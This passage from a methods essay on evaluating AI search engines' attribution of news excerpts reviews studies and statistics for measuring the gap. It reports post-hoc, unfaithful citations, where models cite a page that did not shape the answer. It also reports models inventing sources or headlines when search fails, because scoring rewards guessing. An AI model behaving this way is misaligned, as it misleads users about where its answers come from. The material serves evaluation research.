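Walters and colleagues also compared the two settings prompt by prompt. On prompts where Luna had given an outdated answer with its own search, 12 of 93 cases with the frozen menu were also outdated (13%), compared with 61 of 1,215 (5%) on prompts where it hadn't. Some questions are evidently hard for several models, but most of Luna's failures didn't recur, which is another reason to compare conditions item by item.

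Some models failed even after opening the right page. In one task, the models had to find the outdated line in a list of otherwise true statements. When the researchers repeated the full question after each opened page, the models passed 41 of the 157 checks they had previously failed. This suggests that a long page can reduce the question's influence on the answer. However, the researchers reran only the failures, so random variation could only improve the results.

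They also estimated which answer each layer favoured in three open models. When qwen3-8b failed, its upper layers favoured the new club at first, but its final layers favoured the old one. However, the prompt in this experiment had stated the old club as a fact, so the page contradicted the user's own words as well as the model's memory.

The study is also limited to one commercial model, and most of its prompts required a fixed answer line. In a check without search, that line reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points, so Luna may accept more of them in ordinary conversations. The grading of bad citations is unusually careful, because a person confirmed each one.

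An excerpt has no value that can go out of date, but a model can still answer from the search snippet without opening the page. If the snippet for the portal's reprint shows a headline and a date, the model may give the portal's date as the *Courier*'s publication date.

### Searches that never happen

An engine that doesn't search is effectively in the no-search condition, so any source it names is either remembered or invented. ChatGPT's denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture, described earlier, may be an example. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web*, live search uses a lot of computing power and slows the reply, so products use automated routing to decide when a question needs it. Companies don't disclose how the routing works. Perplexity also gave *Wired* an outdated answer about Maduro, and a spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as "likely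 fraud". The model then used fewer resources to answer it.

*Wired* called such answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff. The Tow Center calls them a product defect, because the companies advertise search as the remedy for that cutoff. For an excerpt test, the Tow Center is right, since deciding whether to search is part of what the product is supposed to do. But its evidence for inconsistent routing is thin, because ChatGPT got the question right two days later, when there was also much more coverage to find. Asking the same question ten times within an hour would have been a better test.

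*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of about 14,000 conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. All the models could search, but 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's came without the model explicitly fetching anything online. Some questions don't need a search, so these aren't failure rates. Logs can also be incomplete, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o disclosed only some of the pages it visited.

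Newer models seem to search more reliably, at least when the question clearly calls for it. When Walters and colleagues let Luna use OpenAI's search to check a changed fact, it searched in all 1,747 episodes. They also cite a study by Kale in which four models searched for 88–94% of the questions that needed a search. A prompt that asks for a headline and web address probably triggers a search most of the time, but the tester should still record whether each reply involved one. If the API has a setting that forces a search, rerunning the items the model answered without searching will show how many of the 30 search losses come from routing alone.

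### Citations attached after the answer

A model can write its answer first and look for a citation afterwards, and some developers build systems to work this way. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) distinguishes these systems from ones that write the answer and its citations in one pass.

Even in a single pass, the citation may have little to do with where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced it. Suppose a model states from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization.

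Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They copied a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had previously left uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

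The abstract overstates the result by presenting the 57% as a share of citations that lack faithfulness. The figure measures how often planted words attracted a citation, for one model and one kind of document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control with no planted words. Planting words in a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. When the altered passage was one the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the model cited it 79–90% of the time. This high rate doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited, and the control figure was therefore 100%. The 55% for Command R+ is hard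 to interpret without the same control.

Another weakness of planting is that the altered passage contains part of the answer. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model then cited that summary for Ledger's role as the Joker. The summary was a poor source, but this doesn't prove that the model had answered without using its original source the first time.

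Changing the facts in the retrieved passages is a more direct test. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a year, everywhere it appeared in those passages. If a model still gave the original value, it must have come from the model's training. Across six open models, this happened for 1.2–15.7% of testable claims. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of these claims still had a citation, although no passage contained the original value any more. The share of claims that came from training depends on how far the researchers moved the dates. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 13.3% to 8.5% when they moved dates by 2–5 years instead of 18–40.

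van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for an explanation inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. Then they swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two runs to see which parts affected its tendency to start a citation. A lot depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that a shallow matching process may decide on the citation while a separate process produces the answer. This fits the other results, but they used a single short document each time and didn't trace how the model produced its answers. The separation is therefore plausible but unproven.

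In an excerpt test, the source is itself the answer, so the citation is less likely to have been added to an answer that came from elsewhere. Still, the model can name the *Courier* from memory and link to whichever page looks closest. The tester can check for this by adapting the changed-fact method to the frozen results. If the *Courier* article appeared on 1 October, the tester changes the date to 7 October in the saved page and in every snippet, then sees which date the model reports. This is most useful for the 20 articles that the model can name without searching, because it shows whether the model used the page at all. The tester has to change the fact everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passage titles unaltered, which roughly doubled the measured rate.

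### Errors in deployed chatbots

Frozen results require control over what the model sees. Suzgun and colleagues tested commercial chatbots with their normal search tools, so they had to work out from each reply what had gone wrong. For 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each of six regional BBC services, in six languages. They put the resulting 2,100 questions to six models:

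| Model | Correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are impressive for news that was only hours old, partly because the questions came with answer options. On one further day, the researchers asked the same questions with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 70–71% without, though the models' ranking didn't change. All the models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages.

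When the researchers also ran the US and Canada questions with search turned off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Blind guessing among five options would score 20%. If a model answered some questions correctly from memory and guessed blindly on the rest, a score of 57% would mean that it answered about 46% from memory. That seems too high for same-day news, so the models were probably ruling out unlikely options. An excerpt test has no options to rule out, so its no-search score is easier to interpret.

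Suzgun and colleagues then sorted all 1,497 errors into eight types:

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant or sufficient | 38.8% |
| Used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
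| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The researchers class the top two types as retrieval errors, which together make up 71.5% of all errors. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), two of the researchers write that models with a correct source "almost always extracted the correct answer". The table is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because it gives only each type's share of the errors. Measuring how often models misread the right source would also require knowing how often they had it.

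Their retrieval category is also broader than the search stage in the four conditions. If the right article was third in the results and the model answered from the first, they count the error as using a related source. With frozen results, the same mistake would count as a failure to choose the right page. In the running example, all 30 search losses and probably most of the 16 reading losses would be retrieval errors. The researchers acknowledge this overlap, which arises because models write their own queries and select their own sources. The 71.5% therefore doesn't show that a better search index would fix most of the errors.

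Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, labelled the errors. All three agreed on only 54.5% of them. In 9.4% of cases each model chose a different label, and a fixed order of priority determined which one was used. Even if all 141 of those cases were wrongly labelled as retrieval errors, retrieval would still account for 62% of errors. Retrieval's majority therefore doesn't depend on how those disagreements were settled, but it could still be wrong if two or more models made the same mistakes.

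### Is answering from a nearby source fabrication?

Suzgun and colleagues argue that using a related source is "not hallucination in the conventional sense", because the model isn't making anything up. In their example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. A model found an English-language industry page that put the figure at 10–12%, and answered 10%. The researchers call this a failure of evidence binding, meaning the model didn't tie its answer to the source the question was about.

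They are right about this example, because a retrieved page supports the figure and so the reply isn't confabulation. The nearest equivalent in an excerpt test is misattribution.

But the argument doesn't cover the whole category. In one subtype, a model couldn't find a speaker's words and reconstructed them from general knowledge. Nothing retrieved supports such a quotation, so it is an invention under the definition used for excerpts. If a model takes the 10% from the industry page and says that the BBC reported it, the attribution is also an invention, because the page supports only the figure.

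The argument is even weaker for the largest category, "Found nothing relevant". A failed search explains why a model lacked the answer, but not why it gave one anyway. In this study, models did so partly because the ordinary questions had five options, none of which was "I don't know". An excerpt test allows the model to decline, so a failed search doesn't justify making up a headline.

### Questions with a false premise

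Suzgun and colleagues also altered one detail in some US and Canada questions. One question credited the Heritage Foundation with a figure that came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Another asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, but the answer option that matched the article's wording described the nine victims. The models could also choose a sixth option, which was that they had too little information. The four models tested had scored 88–96% on normal questions.

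| Model | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Detecting a false detail and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Claude often detected the false detail in a question but still chose a wrong option. Grok detected fewer false details but answered more questions correctly, which the researchers attribute to its search. The test used 100 questions per model, all in English and written to mislead, so its figures are a poor guide to everyday error rates. But they show that a model can do well on well-formed questions and still have a serious weakness.

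Someone testing with excerpts can write a similar test question by asking which *Guardian* article contains the *Courier* passage. A good reply corrects the newspaper or says that it found no such article. If the model gives a *Guardian* headline instead, the tester can check the log to see whether the *Courier* article was in its search results.

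## Calculating and reporting the gap

In the running example, the answer engine names the right source for 150 of the 200 qualified excerpts. Suppose the other 50 replies turn out to be 12 abstentions, 23 misattributions and 15 inventions. The tester also knows from the four conditions at which stage each miss arose, and can combine the two classifications:

| Where the engine lost the item | Abstained | Misattributed | Invented | Total |
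|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own search | 8 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Choosing or reading a result | 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| Page already in the prompt | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 23 | 15 | 50 |

Each miss is counted under the first condition that corrects it, or in the last row if none does. The row totals match the earlier losses of 30, 16 and 4 only if extra help never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If the frozen results had corrected 38 misses but made eight correct answers wrong, the first row would total 38 rather than 30.

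Twelve of the 15 inventions followed a failed search, but a failed search doesn't always lead to an invention. The engine abstained on eight of the 30 items where its search failed. A better index could turn those 30 misses into correct answers. Training the engine to decline when its search fails would leave the number of correct answers at 150 but remove 12 inventions and 10 misattributions. The engine invented a source in 40% of its search failures and 19% of its reading failures, but with only 30 and 16 items, that difference could be chance.

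### Three rates for the same inventions

| Invention rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% of items | 15 / 200 | How often does someone with a traceable excerpt get an invented source? |
| 8.0% of attempted answers | 15 / 188 | If the engine names a source, how likely is it to be invented? |
| 30% of misses | 15 / 50 | When the engine fails, how often does it fail by inventing? |

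The first two rates are close because this engine rarely declines to answer. If it had declined 104 of the 200 excerpts, as Copilot did in the Tow Center's test, 15 invented sources would still be 7.5% of items but 15.6% of attempted answers.

The share of misses that are inventions is useful to a developer but a poor measure of progress, because it can rise as an engine improves. If the next version missed only 20 excerpts and invented sources for ten of them, inventions would rise from 30% to 50% of misses but fall from 7.5% to 5% of all items.

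All three rates cover only excerpts that plain search can trace. The engine also missed 40 of the 50 unqualified excerpts. If it invented a source for 30% of those 40 too, that would add 12 inventions, and the rate over all 250 excerpts would be 10.8%. The tester has to classify those 40 replies to find the actual rate.

### How selection widens the gap

On the 200 qualified excerpts, plain search scores 100% and the engine 75%, a gap of 25 percentage points. On all 250 the gap is smaller, because the engine finds ten sources that plain search missed:

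| | Engine right | Engine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search right | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Plain search wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 90 | 250 |

Plain search finds 80% of the sources and the engine finds 64%, so the gap is 16 points. The engine misses the sources of 50 qualified excerpts, or 20% of all 250, but it also finds ten sources that plain search misses, which narrows the gap by 4 points. Testing only qualified excerpts would leave out the second row of the table, the only place where the engine could do better than plain search.

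Selecting excerpts by whether one search engine finds their sources can create a gap even between two engines that perform equally well. Suppose each engine finds 80% of sources and their misses are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the excerpts whose sources the first engine finds, the first scores 100% and the second scores 80%. Using the second engine to select the excerpts reverses the gap.

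Both gaps are worth reporting. The 25-point gap measures how often the engine fails when the source is known to be findable, and the 16-point gap compares the two methods on news excerpts in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 250 excerpts were drawn at random, so their results extend to other articles from the same 25 newspapers and period, while the results for the 200 extend only to excerpts that plain search can trace.

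The 16-point gap also depends on giving plain search three results while the engine names one source. Plain search put the source first for 160 of the 250 excerpts, the same number the engine found, so counting only first results would reduce the gap to zero. A person who has the excerpt can easily check three links, which is a fair argument for the top-three rule. But a program that takes the first result would do no better than the engine, so the report should give the gap under both rules.

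### Testing whether the gap is chance

The 150 excerpts that both methods trace and the 40 that neither traces don't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 60 on which they disagree. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and plain search would win about 30. It wins 50. With *b* and *c* as the two counts of disagreements, the test statistic is

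(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (50 − 10)² / 60 = 26.7

Two equally good methods would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 26.7 less than once in a million tests.

The test needs all 250 excerpts. On the 200 qualified ones, *b* is 50 and *c* is 0, which gives an even larger statistic of 50. That number is meaningless because the selection ruled out any disagreement that favoured the engine.

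*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version and the one with a "continuity correction", which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, were too cautious. They averaged about 2% false alarms when up to 5% was allowed, so they miss more real differences. The plain formula averaged 4.3% and sometimes went slightly over 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and never exceeded 5% in their scenarios.

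*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, still uses the corrected version. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact version for fewer than 25 disagreements and the corrected one otherwise. In the running example, the correction lowers the statistic only to 25.4, but the choice of version can change whether a close result is significant. In a medical study that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, 16 patients changed in one direction and six in the other. The plain formula gave a p-value of 0.033 and the exact version gave 0.053, so only the first was below the usual 0.05 limit. The tester should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

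The engine's own score needs an interval too. For 150 correct out of 200, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06

so the score is 75%, plus or minus 6 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an alternative formula that standard statistical software includes. For 150 out of 200 the Wilson interval is 69% to 80%, almost the same as the 69% to 81% from the usual formula. In the small cells of the first table it matters a great deal. The engine invented nothing in the four cases where it already had the page, and the usual formula turns that into 0%, plus or minus 0. The Wilson interval runs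 from 0% to 49%.

Both formulas treat the excerpts as independent, but if a newspaper blocks the engine's crawler, the engine could miss every excerpt from that newspaper. Each of the 25 newspapers supplies about eight qualified excerpts. If results within a newspaper have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1, or 1.7, and the margin widens from 6 points to about 8. A similar adjustment would roughly halve the McNemar statistic, which would still be far above 3.84.

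Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their intervals overlap, but this can hide a real difference when both systems answered the same questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, suggests that if one model gets 83 answers right out of 100 and another gets 87, and their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer either. This is sensible when only the totals are available. But suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions, one gets 90 right and the other 83, and they disagree on only nine, eight of which favour the first. Their intervals overlap, yet the mid-p version gives a p-value of about 0.02. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the paired difference with its own standard error. In the running example, the difference over all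 250 excerpts is 16 points, plus or minus 6.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Simple accuracy scores both an abstention and an invented source as zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards guessing, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They add that search doesn't remove the incentive, since a model can still gain by guessing when its search fails.

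Accuracy on attempted answers has the opposite weakness, because an engine that answers one easy excerpt and declines the other 199 scores 100%. A penalty for wrong answers avoids both problems. Here is the running example's engine beside a more cautious one, also invented:

| | Running example | Cautious engine |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 | 140 |
| Wrong | 38 | 12 |
| Declined | 12 | 48 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | 150 | 140 |
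| Score if it costs 1 | 112 | 128 |
| Score if it costs 3 | 36 | 104 |
| Score if it costs 9 | −192 | 32 |

The first engine scores higher only if a wrong answer does little or no more harm than declining to answer. The cautious engine gives ten fewer right answers but 26 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher when a wrong source does more than 0.38 times as much harm as a right one does good. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the first engine would have scored higher by declining every question. The paid tools in the Tow Center's test gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than the free tools, so choosing between them involves the same tradeoff.

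Kalai and colleagues tie the penalty to a confidence target *t*. A wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering improves the expected score only if the model's confidence is above *t*. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (For 75% their paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want the instructions to state the target, because no single model can be best at every penalty when the penalty is unstated. Stating it makes the scoring fair, but ordinary users don't state a penalty, and the wording of a prompt strongly affects how often models invent citations. An excerpt tester can keep the ordinary prompt for the main result and run the version with a stated target separately.

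A tester could also penalize inventions more heavily than misattributions, but it isn't obvious that inventions are worse. A reader who clicks on an invented address discovers the problem at once, but may accept a real article on a similar subject as the source. If the reader never clicks, the invention may do more damage because it puts a nonexistent article into circulation. It is better to publish the count of each error and let readers choose their own weights.

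### Repeating the easy items

The tester should repeat the easy items, because users most expect an engine to get those right every time. If an item counts only when all four runs are right, an engine that always finds the same 150 of 200 sources still scores 75%. An engine with a 75% chance of finding each source on each run would score about 32%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models, then calculated the chance that 16 answers, four for each question in a family, would all be right.

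The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew on this stricter measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 to 29.4 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

The strict measure is designed to penalize even occasional errors heavily. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no error, so the question scores one third. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than 61% because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

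These figures don't predict how consistently an engine will name sources. The models had no search tools, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. On text-only families, the nine best models scored 83–97% on the strict measure. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions. An excerpt test is biased the other way, in favour of its baseline, because it keeps only the items that plain search gets right.

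The method carries over well, though. Suppose the tester runs each of the 200 qualified excerpts four times:

| Result over four runs | Excerpts |
|---|---|
| Right every time | 130 |
| Right in some runs, half the time on average | 40 |
| Never right | 30 |

The average score is still 75%, but the engine finds 85% of the sources at least once and only 65% every time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the same group of institutes, advises evaluators to run several trials per item and document how they combine the results. The tester should also repeat the plain search, because its 100% score comes from the run used to select the items. The tester can add variants by rewording the request and leaving the excerpt unchanged.

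Running 200 excerpts four times each produces 800 replies, but the result is less precise than it would be with 800 different excerpts. Treating the replies as independent would understate the margin of error, at 3 points. The margin is about 5 points when calculated from each excerpt's average over its four runs. More runs reduce the uncertainty about these 200 excerpts, but finding out how the engine does on other articles requires testing more articles.

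An excerpt tester should report abstentions separately from invented sources, to distinguish an engine that is right three times and silent once from one that is right three times and invents a source once. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which seems right for harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of runs, but this lowered its strict score by 4.4 points.

Replies that name a source but express doubt need their own column. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't label the correct answers, so they can't say whether the models hedged more when they were wrong. A tester can check this by recording doubt in both correct and incorrect replies.

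### What a report has to state

Reporting standards for AI tests are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Omissions from a report on an excerpt test invite particular mistakes:

| What to state | What a reader may wrongly conclude without it |
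|---|---|
| How many excerpts the tester drew and how many qualified | Plain search can trace any news excerpt. |
| The baseline's search engine, query and rank limit | Plain search always puts the source first. |
| Separate counts of abstentions, misattributions and inventions | The engine invented a source for every miss. |
| The denominator of each rate | If 30% of misses are inventions, 30% of the engine's citations are invented. |
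| Product, version, settings and date, and whether the tester used the website or the API | The score applies to whatever the company sells now. |
| Runs per excerpt and how the tester combined them | A source found once in four tries is one that users can count on. |
| Intervals, with an allowance for excerpts from the same newspaper | A lead of two points makes one engine better. |
| Which publishers blocked or licensed their articles to each engine | Every miss reflects a poor search. |
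| Who or what graded the replies, and how often a second grader agreed | The error rate contains no grading errors. |
| Who paid for the test, and any ties to the companies | The tester had no stake in the result. |

Readers have already confused misses with inventions, as in the headlines about the Tow Center's 60%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer key may lack a valid alternative, so a mismatch doesn't by itself establish a hallucination or its cause. In an excerpt test, for example, the engine may cite a reprint that the key doesn't list.

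The report should also describe the task narrowly, as tracing verbatim excerpts from 25 newspapers. If the tester adjusted the prompt, the report should say which excerpts were used to adjust it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping such items separate from those used for the final score, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

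The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per excerpt, giving the baseline's rank and the class of each reply. Readers can then change the denominator, the rank limit or the penalty for a wrong answer and recalculate the results. Publishing the text of the excerpts is a harder decision. It lets others check the answer key, but later models may train on the text and engines may find the test's data file. The AAIMES Network proposes holding back part of a test set but leaves open how much. A tester can publish every row of results, release the text of half the excerpts, and keep the other half for a rerun.
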